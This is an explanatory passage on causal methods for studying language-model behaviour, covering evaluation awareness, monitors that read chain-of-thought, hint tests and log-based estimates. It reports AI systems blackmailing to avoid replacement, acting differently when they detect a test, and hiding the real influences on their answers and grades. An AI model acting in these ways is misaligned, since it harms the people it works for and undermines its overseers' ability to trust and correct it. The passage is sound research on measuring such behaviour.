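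QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the change. This does not prove that it refuses because it recognises tests, since refusals fell even in runs that contained no talk of tests, and the loss of that talk explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. The selected neurons also wrote directly to the part of the network's activations that produces refusals. When Feng and colleagues kept this contribution intact and suppressed the rest, talk of tests stayed rare but about half of the lost refusals returned, so about that much of the apparent effect of awareness came from interfering with refusal itself.

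If these shares can be added, about 40% of the drop remains, and part of it could come from a change in unstated recognition. A probe's score for such recognition did fall when the researchers changed the neurons. On prompts where the model had not yet begun to reason, the score fell by 1.98 units when they changed 30,000 selected neurons and by 1.07 units when they changed 30,000 random ones. More than half of the 1.98-unit fall was therefore not specific to the neurons associated with tests.

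### Do the results conflict?

Most of these experiments changed different variables, so their results are compatible. In the invented model, setting the claim has no effect, while setting the reading raises the blackmail rate from 5% to 60%. Similarly, a sentence inserted midway through the reasoning may have little effect even if a notice at the start of the prompt has a large one.

The results for QwQ-32B are harder to reconcile. When Feng and colleagues suppressed awareness, the model refused less often, but when Abdelnabi and Salem did so, it carried out fewer harmful tasks. Feng and colleagues had a language model classify refusals, while Abdelnabi and Salem checked whether the answer contained a filled-in request to a document tool. The edits also changed different parts of the network. Much of the effect in Feng and colleagues' experiment bypassed awareness, so side effects of the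 edits could easily determine whether compliance rose or fell.

Telling a model "This is a test" may also give it two beliefs with opposite effects. One is that nothing real is at stake, which could make a harmful task seem acceptable. The other is that someone will judge the answer, which could make the model more careful, or more eager to do what it was asked. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that awareness of being tested may lead a model either to please the examiner or to ignore consequences. An invented university mainly suggests that nothing is at stake, whereas the sentence used by Betley and colleagues is about being judged.

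A factorial design could separate the effect of believing that the customer records are invented from the effect of expecting a reviewer to read the answer. The engineer could tell the system that each is true or false, and test all four combinations. If invented records lower the refusal rate and a reviewer raises it, a notice that implies both could raise the rate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

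### A notice as an instrument

When an experimenter can't set a variable directly, she can sometimes set something that moves it. Statisticians call this an instrument. For a notice to be an instrument for belief, it must change the belief, the experimenter must assign it independently of the system's state, and it must affect the behaviour only through the belief. If the belief has the same effect in every run, that effect is

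[P(y | do(notice)) − P(y | do(no notice))] / [P(b | do(notice)) − P(b | do(no notice))],

where y is the behaviour and b is the belief that this is a test. The numerator is easy to measure. The denominator requires a way to tell whether the model has the belief in a given run.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism (a model trained to have a particular property) that provides such a sign. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to keep using the symbol but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers when the researchers told the model in the system prompt only that it belonged to this family, and in 94.3% when they also told it that this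 was an evaluation.

Suppose that the same notice raised refusals from 60% to 78%. These refusal rates are invented. The formula gives 18 / 89.3, so the belief would raise refusals by about 20 points. But suppose that 10 of the 18 points came from another route, for instance because any official-sounding notice makes the model more careful. The true effect of the belief would then be 8 / 89.3, or 9 points. In general, if β is the effect of the belief, π the notice's effect on the belief and γ its effect by other routes, the formula gives

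β + γ/π.

Assigning the notice at random doesn't remove γ, and neither do more runs. A weak instrument, meaning one that barely changes the belief, magnifies the error because γ is divided by a small π. Donnelly and colleagues also tried a notice saying that the model was deployed, which lowered the symbol's rate on HarmBench only from 5.0% to 3.3%. With that notice, a one-point side effect on refusals would shift the estimate by 1 / 0.017, or about 59 percentage points.

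The engineer can look for side effects by trying several notices. If only the belief matters, two notices that change it equally should change refusals equally. A clear difference shows that at least one notice also affects refusals in some other way. Equal changes are weaker evidence that only the belief matters, since all the notices might make the model more cautious in the same way.

The symbol is also an imperfect measure of belief. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it appeared in 99.7% of answers. Adding a notice that this was not an evaluation reduced the rate to 0.1%, although the questions still looked like an exam. The notice may have changed whether the model recognised the test, or the model may have learned to leave out the symbol when told that the rule doesn't apply. Across prompts, the symbol was associated with the original model's remarks about exam-like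 questions, but not with its remarks that a user might be testing its behaviour.

Reading the belief from activations didn't work reliably either. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods to predict the symbol before it appeared. They scored each method by how often it ranked a run with the symbol above a run without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method in each family had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks, and on one benchmark none of them clearly beat guessing.

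The symbol would have been most useful in agentic misalignment scenarios, the family of tests that includes the blackmail experiment, but it was rarest there. It appeared in 0.2% of runs, and in only 0.4% when the prompt included an explicit statement that this was an evaluation. These scenarios looked very different from the benchmark questions used in training. Before that training, the model mentioned that someone might be testing it in 13.5% of its runs on the same scenarios.

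## Did the variable cause a particular answer, and does the system say so?

On Tuesday the assistant refused a customer with a paid account, and she wants to know whether it would have helped her if the account had been free. The engineer sends her message many times to copies of the assistant in the state it was in that day. They refuse 60% of the time when the account label is set to "paid" and 30% when it is set to "free". The label clearly affects how often the assistant refuses this message, but it might still have refused her if the account had been free.

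### What the two rates imply

For any given set of random numbers, the assistant either refuses under both labels, refuses under only one of them, or helps under both. Let a be the share of runs in which it refuses only under "paid", b the share in which it refuses only under "free", and c the share in which it refuses under both. The two refusal rates are then

p₁ = a + c (under "paid")

p₀ = b + c (under "free")

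The customer is asking about a/p₁, the share of refusals under "paid" that would not have occurred under "free". Subtracting the two equations gives a = p₁ − p₀ + b, and b cannot be negative, so a is at least p₁ − p₀. All the runs counted in a end in help under "free", which happens in a share 1 − p₀ of runs, so a is at most 1 − p₀. Dividing by p₁ gives

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ a/p₁ ≤ (1 − p₀)/p₁

A lower limit below 0 is set to 0, and an upper limit above 1 is set to 1. With rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the limits are 0.5 and 1.17, so the label caused between half and all of the refusals under "paid".

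Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, call this share the probability of necessity and prove that the bounds can't be narrowed without further assumptions. Two hypothetical assistants show why. Each draws a random number E between 0 and 1, and both refuse under "paid" when E is below 0.6. Under "free", the first refuses when E is below 0.3 and the second when E is above 0.7. The two assistants have the same refusal rate under each label, but the label causes half of the first assistant's refusals under "paid" and all of the second's.

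The second assistant also refuses some requests only under "free", so the label "paid" sometimes prevents a refusal. If the engineer can rule out such cases, b is 0 and the lower bound is exact. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention". Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. The lower bound is then above one half, which meets the legal standard of "more probable than not". The rule is conservative, because the true share can exceed one half even when the risk has not doubled.

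The range is narrow when the outcome hardly ever occurs without the variable. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when it faced a threat of replacement but no goal conflict, and in none of 100 runs when it faced neither. The true rate with neither could still be as high as about 3%, so at least about 96% of the blackmail in the runs with the threat would not have occurred without the threat.

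The engineer also learns more from rates for one message than from rates for a mixture of messages. Suppose an assistant uses no randomness, and it refuses 30% of messages only under "paid", 30% under both labels and 40% under neither. The overall rates are again 0.6 and 0.3, so the range is still one half to 1. But she could rerun each refused message once under "free" and see exactly which refusals the label caused. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2024) gives bounds she can use if she treats partial help as a separate outcome or the company adds a third type of account.

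### Rerunning with the same random numbers

The engineer might test whether the label caused Tuesday's answer by repeating the run with the same random numbers and the label set to "free". This gives a definite answer only if she makes an assumption about how the random numbers select words.

One way to select a word is to give every possible word a segment of the line from 0 to 1, as long as its probability, and pick the word whose segment contains a random number. The result then depends on the order of the segments. An example in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) has four possible outcomes:

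| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the intervention | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the intervention | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the segments follow the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 covers the range from 0.25 to 0.5 before the intervention, and outcome 3 covers the same range afterwards. Every run that produced outcome 2 would therefore have produced outcome 3, even though outcome 2 is as likely as before and outcome 3 has become less likely. If outcome 2 comes first, it covers 0 to 0.25 both times, and none of those runs would change. The probabilities are the same for both orders, so no amount of data can show which order is correct.

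The assistant's software lists words in one particular order, so there is a fact about what it would have written if the customer's account type had been different. The engineer can find out if she can restore the exact random state, which takes more than reusing a seed. But the answer could change if a programmer re-sorted the list, which would make no difference to how the assistant treats customers. An answer that depends on the sorting is a poor reply to someone who asks whether her account type mattered.

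Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, propose a method that does not depend on the order. A language model gives each possible next word w a score ℓ(w), and the probability of the word is proportional to the exponential of its score. The method adds an independent random number U(w) to each score and picks the word with the highest total:

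next word = argmax_w [ℓ(w) + U(w)]

If each U(w) follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, this produces every word with the same probability as ordinary sampling. Once we know all the U values, the whole text is determined. For a text that already exists, the procedure is:

1. Draw U values at random from those under which each word of the text would have won.
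2. Change the prompt or the model, and keep the U values.
3. Generate the text again.

Repeating this gives a distribution over the texts the system would have written. To do so, the engineer needs the model's scores, which many providers do not reveal.

Under this method, a change can turn word i into word j only if it raises j's score relative to i's, because i had the higher total before and the random numbers stay the same. In the example with four outcomes, a run that gave outcome 2 could change only to outcome 4. If refusing or helping were a single choice, a run that helped under "paid" could not have refused under "free", since "free" makes refusal less likely. Then b would be 0, and the answer to Tuesday's customer would be that the label caused exactly half of such refusals. That figure is exact because the method assumes "no prevention". Real refusals take many words, and once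 the two texts differ, the model chooses each later word in a different context, so the label's share can be more than half.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model and kept the prompt. They compared GPT2-XL, an older language model, with a copy they had edited to try to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris, inferred the noise behind each one, and used it to generate the sentence again with the edited copy. The new version named Rome in 54.6% of cases and still named Paris in the rest. Other details also changed. In one original sentence, the Louvre was founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre; in the new version, it was founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

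The main objection is that other noise models reproduce the same probabilities but give different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend their choice of Gumbel noise by precedent. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described choices as comparisons between noisy scores, and if the noise on each score is independent, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. But the data don't require the noise to be independent. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021), for example, builds an alternative from a square table of Gumbel numbers and swaps its rows and columns to generate the counterfactual. The engineer can report a figure from any of these methods if she names the noise model and gives the bounds beside the figure.

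### One observation of an unknown agent

Sometimes the system can't be rerun, for instance when the developer has withdrawn the model and only a transcript of the incident remains. Déletang and colleagues studied a small version of this problem. Two rooms each contained a red and a green pill, and one of the two gates opened at random. An unknown agent went through the open gate and took the red pill. The question was whether it would also have taken the red pill if the other gate had been open.

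To answer without resetting the agent, the researchers trained two reference agents, one to collect red pills and one to collect green pills. They assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. After seeing it take a red pill, they put the probability that it was a red-loving agent at 0.996. The probability that it would have taken red behind the other gate was 0.992. We can reproduce this figure by supposing that an agent takes its preferred colour with probability 0.996 each time, independently of the other gate:

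0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992

Most of this certainty comes from the choice of reference agents. Suppose we add a third type, equally common, that takes red behind the left gate and green behind the right one. An unknown agent that took red behind the left gate is now about equally likely to be a red-loving agent or one of the new type. The probability that it would have taken red behind the right gate therefore falls to about one half, even though the observation is the same. Déletang and colleagues conclude that nobody can make meaningful counterfactual claims about a single agent without a suitable reference population.

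### What hint experiments count

The engineer could also look for the cause of Tuesday's refusal in the assistant's chain of thought. This would work if the reasoning reliably mentioned the account type whenever the account type changed the answer. Researchers test this kind of reliability by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Whether the answer depends on the reasoning is a separate question, which researchers test by editing the reasoning, as they did with remarks about being evaluated.

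Miles Turpin and colleagues used such tests in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues applied them to newer reasoning models in 2025. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes both studies as showing that models frequently base their answers on a hint without mentioning it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the reasoning models in Chen's study stated their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. That figure is a rough summary, because the rate varied between models and kinds of hint.

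*CRoS* (2026) describes a recent version of the count. The researchers choose questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. They count the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and use a second language model to identify those in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. The remaining cases are unreported influences.

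Some of these switches may be ordinary variation between runs, as with other counts of changed answers. If a hint raises the rate of a certain wrong answer from 10% to 40%, then by the lower-bound formula, at least three quarters of those answers would not have occurred without the hint. Up to a quarter might have occurred anyway, and in those cases there may have been no influence for the reasoning to report. *CRoS* reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the suggested wrong answer by chance.

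These tests also cover only one cue, which the researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to misleading reasoning that occurs without one, as when a model answers "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" It also reports cases where the reasoning gives no false explanation but leaves out important parts of the decision.

Betley and colleagues note that recent models often ignore hints, which makes tests based on hints less informative. They use bets on odd quantities to test whether a model's own preference for a good cause influences its answer. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and an estimate below 40 million would benefit the cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, it lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million while repeating that it was giving an honest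 answer. A Qwen model with a threshold of 16.5 million wrote that it should aim above the threshold to support the cause, and answered 27 million.

Neither transcript proves that the bet determined the model's estimate, since the model might have given an estimate on the same side without it. Betley and colleagues point out that you can't detect such a bias from a single run, and suggest that this may make the bias hard to remove by reinforcement learning. They could read only summaries of the reasoning for most closed models, though they checked the full text for some Claude models and tasks.

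The researchers also tested a more ordinary task, in which coding agents graded answers that were all written by one language model but labelled with the names of several. All the agents gave higher grades to answers labelled with a more capable model's name, and their reports to the user mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected the grades.

### How often the reasoning reveals a real cause

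Fu and colleagues address the problem that a model might have given the hinted answer even without the hint. Their monitor, a second language model, flags an outcome if the chain of thought suggests that an addition to the prompt, such as a hint, influenced that outcome. The monitor flags a share d of all outcomes that occur with the addition present. A safety researcher wants to know r, the share it flags among the outcomes that would not have occurred without the addition, which Fu and colleagues call the causal recall.

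Let R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, the smallest possible share of outcomes that the addition caused. If p₁ is greater than p₀, their theorem states that

max(0, (d + R − 1)/R) ≤ r ≤ min(1, d/R)

Suppose the assistant refuses 100 messages under "paid", the monitor flags 70 of these refusals as influenced by the label, and R is 0.5. The label then caused at least 50 refusals. If it caused exactly 50, at most 50 of the 70 flags can fall on the other refusals. At least 20 must fall on refusals that the label caused, so r is at least 20/50, or 0.4. If the monitor flagged all 50 refusals that the label caused, r is 1. If the label caused more than 50 refusals, r falls in a narrower range within these limits. The monitor could therefore be missing anywhere from none to 60% of the refusals that the label caused.

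More runs make the estimates of d, p₁ and p₀ more precise but do not close the gap between 0.4 and 1. Each run has one label, so the engineer never sees what the same run would have produced under the other. With refusal rates of 0.6 and 0.3, both of these assistants fit her data exactly:

| Share of all runs under "paid" | Recall 0.4 | Recall 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only under "paid", flagged | 12% | 30% |
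| Refuses only under "paid", not flagged | 18% | 0% |
| Refuses under both labels, flagged | 30% | 12% |
| Refuses under both labels, not flagged | 0% | 18% |

In both columns, 42% of runs are flagged refusals and 18% are unflagged refusals, and the researcher can observe only these rates. Fu and colleagues prove that every value in the range fits these rates equally well unless she knows more about how the model or the monitor works.

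The upper end of the range was already in use as a score, which Melody Guan and colleagues proposed in 2025 under the name minimal-criterion sensitivity. It would give the monitor in this example a perfect 1. Fu and colleagues recommend reporting the lower end too, because the choice of end can reverse a comparison. When they compared two versions of one small Qwen model on a set of logic questions with answer cues, a score based on the upper end rose by 12 points and one based on the lower end fell by 6. Fu and colleagues say that a research note by Guan, Xie and Baker (October 2026) independently derives equivalent bounds.

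An experimenter can narrow the range by choosing outcomes that are rare without the addition. If the refusal rate under "free" were 5% instead of 30%, R would be about 0.92, and a detection rate of 0.7 would put r between 0.67 and 0.76. If the assistant never refused under "free", r would equal 0.7. A monitor can achieve high recall by flagging everything, so Fu and colleagues also measure how often it raises no flag when the outcome does not occur.

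One of their examples shows how hard a single case can be to judge. They asked a Qwen model to name the main selling point of an app that was marketed as privacy-friendly but collected its users' data. The prompt added that leaving out privacy could cost downloads and a promotion. In its reasoning, the model rejected gaining downloads through deception, but it still recommended advertising privacy. Two of the three monitors never flagged the addition in four readings, and the third flagged it once. If the model would have recommended privacy without the addition, which is plausible for an app with that marketing, the monitors missed nothing that counts towards causal recall.

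Causal recall also leaves out influences that do not change the outcome. Fu and colleagues imagine a model that follows a correct hint 80% of the time and, independently, would find the right answer without it 25% of the time. The hint changes the answer from wrong to right in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of runs. In another 20%, the model follows the hint but would have given the same answer without it. If its reasoning mentions the hint in those runs, the report is still accurate.

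## When can an effect be calculated without a new experiment?

The engineer can rerun Tuesday's message only while she has access to the version of the assistant that answered it. Once the provider withdraws that version, she may have only the usage logs. She has a similar problem if she ran an experiment on a test set and now wants to know the effect among real customers, who send different requests. In both cases, she may be able to calculate the effect she wants from the data she has, but only by relying on the assumptions in a causal graph.

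### The three rules of do-calculus

Each rule of Pearl's do-calculus rewrites an expression that contains "do". If a series of these steps leads to an expression without "do", the engineer can estimate that expression from logs. Whether a rule applies depends on the paths in the graph, where a path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. According to the definition that Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) give in *External Validity*, a set of variables blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

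- The path contains a variable from the set, and at least one of the path's arrows leaves that variable.
- Two of the path's arrows meet head to head at a variable, and the set contains neither that variable nor anything it influences.

If a set of variables blocks every path between two other variables, it separates them, and the two are independent once we know the values in the set. For example, Z blocks the path X ← W → Z → Y. The path X → Y ← Z is blocked until we condition on Y. Suppose X is whether a message is hard, Z is whether it came from a paid account, and Y is whether an assistant refuses it. If the assistant refuses exactly the messages that are hard or come from a paid account, X and Z could be unrelated overall, but every refused message from a free account must be hard.

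In the rules below, A stands for variables that someone has already set, B for one or more variables the rule acts on, and C for other variables that we only observe. A and C can be empty.

**Rule 1** adds or removes an observation:

P(y | do(a), b, c) = P(y | do(a), c)

The first rule of Pearl's do-calculus tells us when we can ignore an observed variable B while calculating the effect of setting A on an outcome Y, given another observed variable C. It applies if A and C separate Y from B in the causal graph after we delete every arrow into A, because B then gives no further information about Y.

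**Rule 2** exchanges an action for an observation:

P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), b, c)

Rule 2 of Pearl's do-calculus lets us replace setting B with observing B when we calculate the distribution of Y, with A set and C observed. It applies if A and C separate Y from B in the causal graph after we delete every arrow into A and every arrow out of B. Deleting the arrows out of B removes B's own effects, so any path still open between B and Y would make observing B differ from setting it.

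**Rule 3** adds or removes an action:

P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), c)

We can ignore an intervention on B if A and C separate Y from B after we delete all arrows into A and B, because setting B then can't affect the outcome Y. However, we keep the arrows into any variable in B that still influences a variable in C once the arrows into A are gone. We can learn about B's causes by observing an effect of B, and setting B would remove that information.

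*Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources* (2019) points out that rule 1 is redundant, a result it credits to Huang and Valtorta. We can add an action with rule 3 and then exchange it for an observation with rule 2, which gives the same result as adding the observation directly with rule 1.

### Back-door adjustment

In the support assistant's graph, whether the customer is a firm (W) influences the account type (X) and the kind of request (Z), and both X and Z may influence refusals (Y). By ordinary probability,

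P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

Rule 3 lets us replace P(z | do(x)) with P(z) because, once we delete the arrow into X, the only path from X to Z runs through Y. Two arrows on that path point into Y, so the path is blocked. This makes sense because relabelling an account doesn't change what the customer asks.

Rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). Once we delete the arrow out of X, only the path through W and Z is left, and Z blocks it. The result is the back-door adjustment formula:

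P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

A back-door path from X to Y is one that starts with an arrow into X. The back-door adjustment formula works for any set of variables that X does not influence and that blocks every such path.

Suppose another month's logs contain equal numbers of requests from paying and free customers. Hard requests make up 80% of the paying customers' requests and 20% of the free customers'. The assistant refuses 50% of the hard requests and 10% of the easy ones, whatever the account type.

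| | Hard requests | Easy requests | All requests, as logged | All requests, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Free | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30 |

The adjustment gives both groups the same mix of requests, half hard and half easy, and the gap of 24 percentage points disappears.

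If the logs recorded which customers are firms, the engineer could adjust for W instead, because every back-door path passes through it. This would work even if firms' requests differed in ways that nobody recorded, as long as nothing else that affects refusals also influenced the account type. She should not adjust for anything the account type influences, such as the page of instructions the software adds, because that could remove the effect she wants to measure.

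### When the logs fit more than one answer

An effect is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also give the same value for the effect. An unrecorded confounder can make an effect unidentifiable. For example, some hard requests might come with an attached file that the logs don't keep, and the assistant might refuse those requests more often.

| Hard requests | Share with a file | Refusal rate with a file | Refusal rate without a file | Refusal rate in the logs |
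|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 75% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Free | 25% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The label "paid" now lowers the chance of refusal by 20 percentage points for every hard request. But paying customers attach files more often, which raises their refusal rate by the same amount, so the logs look the same as before. Adjusting for difficulty again gives 0.30 for both account types. If the company gave every message the same label, the true refusal rates would be 0.28 with "paid" and 0.38 with "free". More log data wouldn't help the engineer tell this assistant from one that ignores the label. She would need a record of the files or of what determined the account type.

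The formula also needs a refusal rate for every combination of account type and kind of request, so all these combinations have to occur. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, call this the positivity assumption. It is also known as overlap.

Suppose the company's software puts the line "priority support" above every paid message and never above a free one. One assistant might respond to the account type and ignore the priority line, another might do the reverse, and their logs would be identical. Any formula has only the logs as data, so it would give the same answer for both assistants and be wrong for at least one of them. The matched mazes, where each floor type always went with the same pill side, had this problem too.

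Combinations that are merely rare make the estimate imprecise. If the logs contained only ten hard requests from free customers, the estimated refusal rate for that group would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, no matter how many other messages they contained.

### The front-door formula and completeness

In some cases the engineer can calculate an effect even though nobody recorded the confounder. Suppose the assistant never sees the account type. The software uses it only to choose between a business page and a standard page of instructions, and a random fault sends 10% of messages the wrong page. Nobody recorded which customers are firms or what they asked. If M is the page, Pearl's front-door formula is

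P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′).

The inner sum uses back-door adjustment to find the effect of the page, with the account type as the variable to adjust for. The outer sum then weights the pages by how often each account type receives them. Suppose that half of the messages come from paying customers and the logs show these refusal rates:

| | Business page | Standard page |
|---|---|---|
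| Paid | 50% | 40% |
| Free | 30% | 20% |

In the logs, the assistant refuses 49% of paying customers' messages and 21% of free customers' messages. It would refuse 40% of messages if everyone got the business page and 30% if everyone got the standard page. Setting the account type to "paid" therefore gives a refusal rate of 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 30% = 39%, and setting it to "free" gives 31%. The effect is 8 percentage points, compared with a 28-point difference in the raw logs.

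This result requires that the account type affect refusals only through the page and that only the account type and the random fault determine the page. The fault is necessary because without it, every paying customer would get the business page and there would be no overlap.

In 2006, Huang and Valtorta proved in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (posted online in 2012) that the three rules are complete, as did Shpitser and Pearl in separate work. This means that if the graph and the joint distribution of the recorded variables determine an effect, some sequence of the rules and ordinary probability leads to a formula for it. If no sequence does, an engineer needs other data or a stronger assumption, such as that the effects are linear or that the variables do not interact.

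Kivva and colleagues confirm this result and extend their analysis to people who have only fragments of the data. Their counterexample is a graph with four recorded variables, where the data give the joint distributions of three pairs. These determine the joint distribution of a fourth pair, but no sequence of the rules derives it. The 2006 guarantee therefore doesn't cover an engineer who has one log of account types and requests, another of requests and refusals, and no log with all three. If she can't derive a formula from these logs, the effect may still be identifiable.

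### Estimates from real chat logs

Some recent studies use chat logs to estimate how an assistant's replies affect its users. Logs are more useful for studying users than for studying the model, because researchers can reset a model but not a person. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated whether a refusal makes users less likely to send another message. An experiment would have required the model to answer risky requests that it would otherwise refuse. Companies that use another firm's model also usually can't change when it refuses.

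Kireyev used two public conversation datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which together covered 15 models. When a model refuses a prompt in one conversation and answers an identical one in another, the difference comes from random sampling, much like a coin toss. Most prompts are not identical, so Kireyev adjusted for each prompt's embedding and a score for its risk.

Users of Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. After adjustment, the difference was 3 points, with a 95% interval from a 6.4-point decrease to a 0.2-point increase. Most of the original gap arose because refusals were concentrated among risky prompts, and users who sent those prompts were less likely to continue whatever the reply. For the original GPT-4 of March 2023, refusals still reduced continuation by 17.4 points after adjustment.

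An unrecorded confounder could still distort these results. For example, a prompt might contain a sign of an attempted jailbreak (a trick to get around the model's safeguards) that the model detects but the embedding does not capture. Kireyev calculated how strongly a hidden confounder would have to affect refusals to overturn each result. For six of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched conversations. This provides only limited reassurance, because the calculation uses matched pairs and the main estimates do not. For two of the six, including Koala-13b, the main estimate could not be distinguished from zero.

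Lack of overlap also limited the study. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and the estimated probability of a refusal was above 0.9 for nearly half of its prompts. Kireyev left the model out of the main results because it had answered too few comparable prompts. A company whose model refuses very consistently may be unable to estimate the effect of those refusals from its logs.

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose that companies also log at least one reply that a chatbot could have given but didn't, and how probable that reply was relative to the one it gave. In their example, a chatbot gives more factual replies to people who ask about homework, and those people also use it more. From ordinary logs, an analyst could conclude that facts increase use, even if people who ask about relationships don't want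 more facts. Athey and colleagues show that the additional records identify an effect even if unrecorded traits of the user influence both the possible replies and the user's reaction.

The identified effect includes everything that usually comes with the feature in the chatbot's replies. If its factual replies also tend to be less warm, the estimated effect of facts includes the effect of less warmth. A company needs to know this combined effect if it plans to steer the chatbot towards factual replies, but the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the facts.

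Neither method would solve the engineer's problem with account types. Both use the randomness in a model's replies to learn about the users, but she wants to know how a context variable affects the replies, and sampling replies at random doesn't change who has a paid account.

### When the experimenter sets the variable

If the engineer can still run the assistant, replaying stored messages with randomly chosen labels is better than any of these adjustments. Because the labels are random, a single application of rule 2 gives P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x).

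The rules still help decide which comparisons are safe within an experiment. She can compare the labels separately for hard and easy requests, because the label doesn't affect the request. But if she tests the labels on live customers and compares only those who wrote back, she may create a false difference, because a refusal affects who writes back.

They can also help when she has randomised one variable and wants to know the effect of another. Suppose she randomised the page of instructions but not the account type. If the account type affects refusals only through the page and the two conditions of the front-door example hold, she can combine her experiment with the logs:

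P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) P(y | do(m))

The first factor comes from the logs and the second from the experiment.

### From the test to deployment

In the second case, the engineer has measured an effect in a test and wants to know its size in deployment. Suppose the label "paid" raises the refusal rate by 0.20 for hard requests and by 0 for easy ones. If 80% of the test requests are hard, the average effect in the test is 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16. If only 10% of customers' requests are hard, the average effect in deployment is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. The assistant is the same in both settings, but the average differs because the label's effect depends on whether a request is hard, and customers send a smaller share of hard requests.

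Pearl and Bareinboim call this kind of transfer transport. With an asterisk for probabilities in deployment, their formula for this case is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

The experiment supplies the refusal rate for each label and kind of request, and the deployment logs supply the share of each kind.

The engineer draws a selection diagram to decide whether the formula applies. She adds a variable for the setting, test or deployment, and draws an arrow from it to every variable whose equation or noise may differ between the two. Here the only such arrow goes to Z. Rule 1 then lets her drop the setting from the refusal rate once she knows x and z, and rule 3 lets her replace the share of each kind of request under do(x) with its ordinary share in deployment.

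The missing arrow from the setting to Y is a strong assumption, because it means that an assistant given the same label and the same kind of request refuses equally often in both settings. This would be false if deployment used a newer model or different tools, if the assistant behaved differently because it recognised the test, or if "hard" requests were harder in the test than in use. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", but a selection diagram at least makes these assumptions visible.

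An average corrected by a formula can still be imprecise. Suppose the engineer tested 800 hard messages and 200 easy ones with each label. The assistant refused 50% of hard messages marked "paid", 30% of hard messages marked "free", and 10% of easy messages with either label. The average effect in the test is 0.16, with a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.20. In deployment, the estimated effect is 0.02, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.07. The interval is wider because 90% of the weight now falls on easy messages, which she tested least. If she had known the deployment mix in advance, she could have tested more of them.

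Some differences between two settings don't require reweighting. Suppose real customers mark more messages as urgent than testers do, but both groups make the same requests and the assistant never sees the mark. The effect measured in the test carries over unchanged, and reweighting by urgency could introduce an error if hard requests are more often marked urgent. If the settings differ in which page of instructions each account type receives, the calculation requires the share of each page for each account type in deployment. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that takes any selection diagram and returns a correct formula whenever one exists.

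Chat logs provide evidence that effects differ between populations. Kireyev estimated that a refusal by GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in a sample of general WildChat traffic, but by 2.9 points in a sample selected for risky prompts. Both samples came from the same model version and platform. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat users with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user.

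### Conditions that the test never included

The transport formula can reweight only the conditions that the experiment covered. Déletang and colleagues illustrated this with two agents that had to collect a reward in a square room. One trained with rewards anywhere in the room, and the other only with rewards in the southern quarter. In tests with every reward in the south, the agents succeeded with probabilities of 0.988 and 0.965, so both seemed to have learned the task. The researchers then moved the reward to other parts of the room and estimated the success rates from 1,000 runs per agent.

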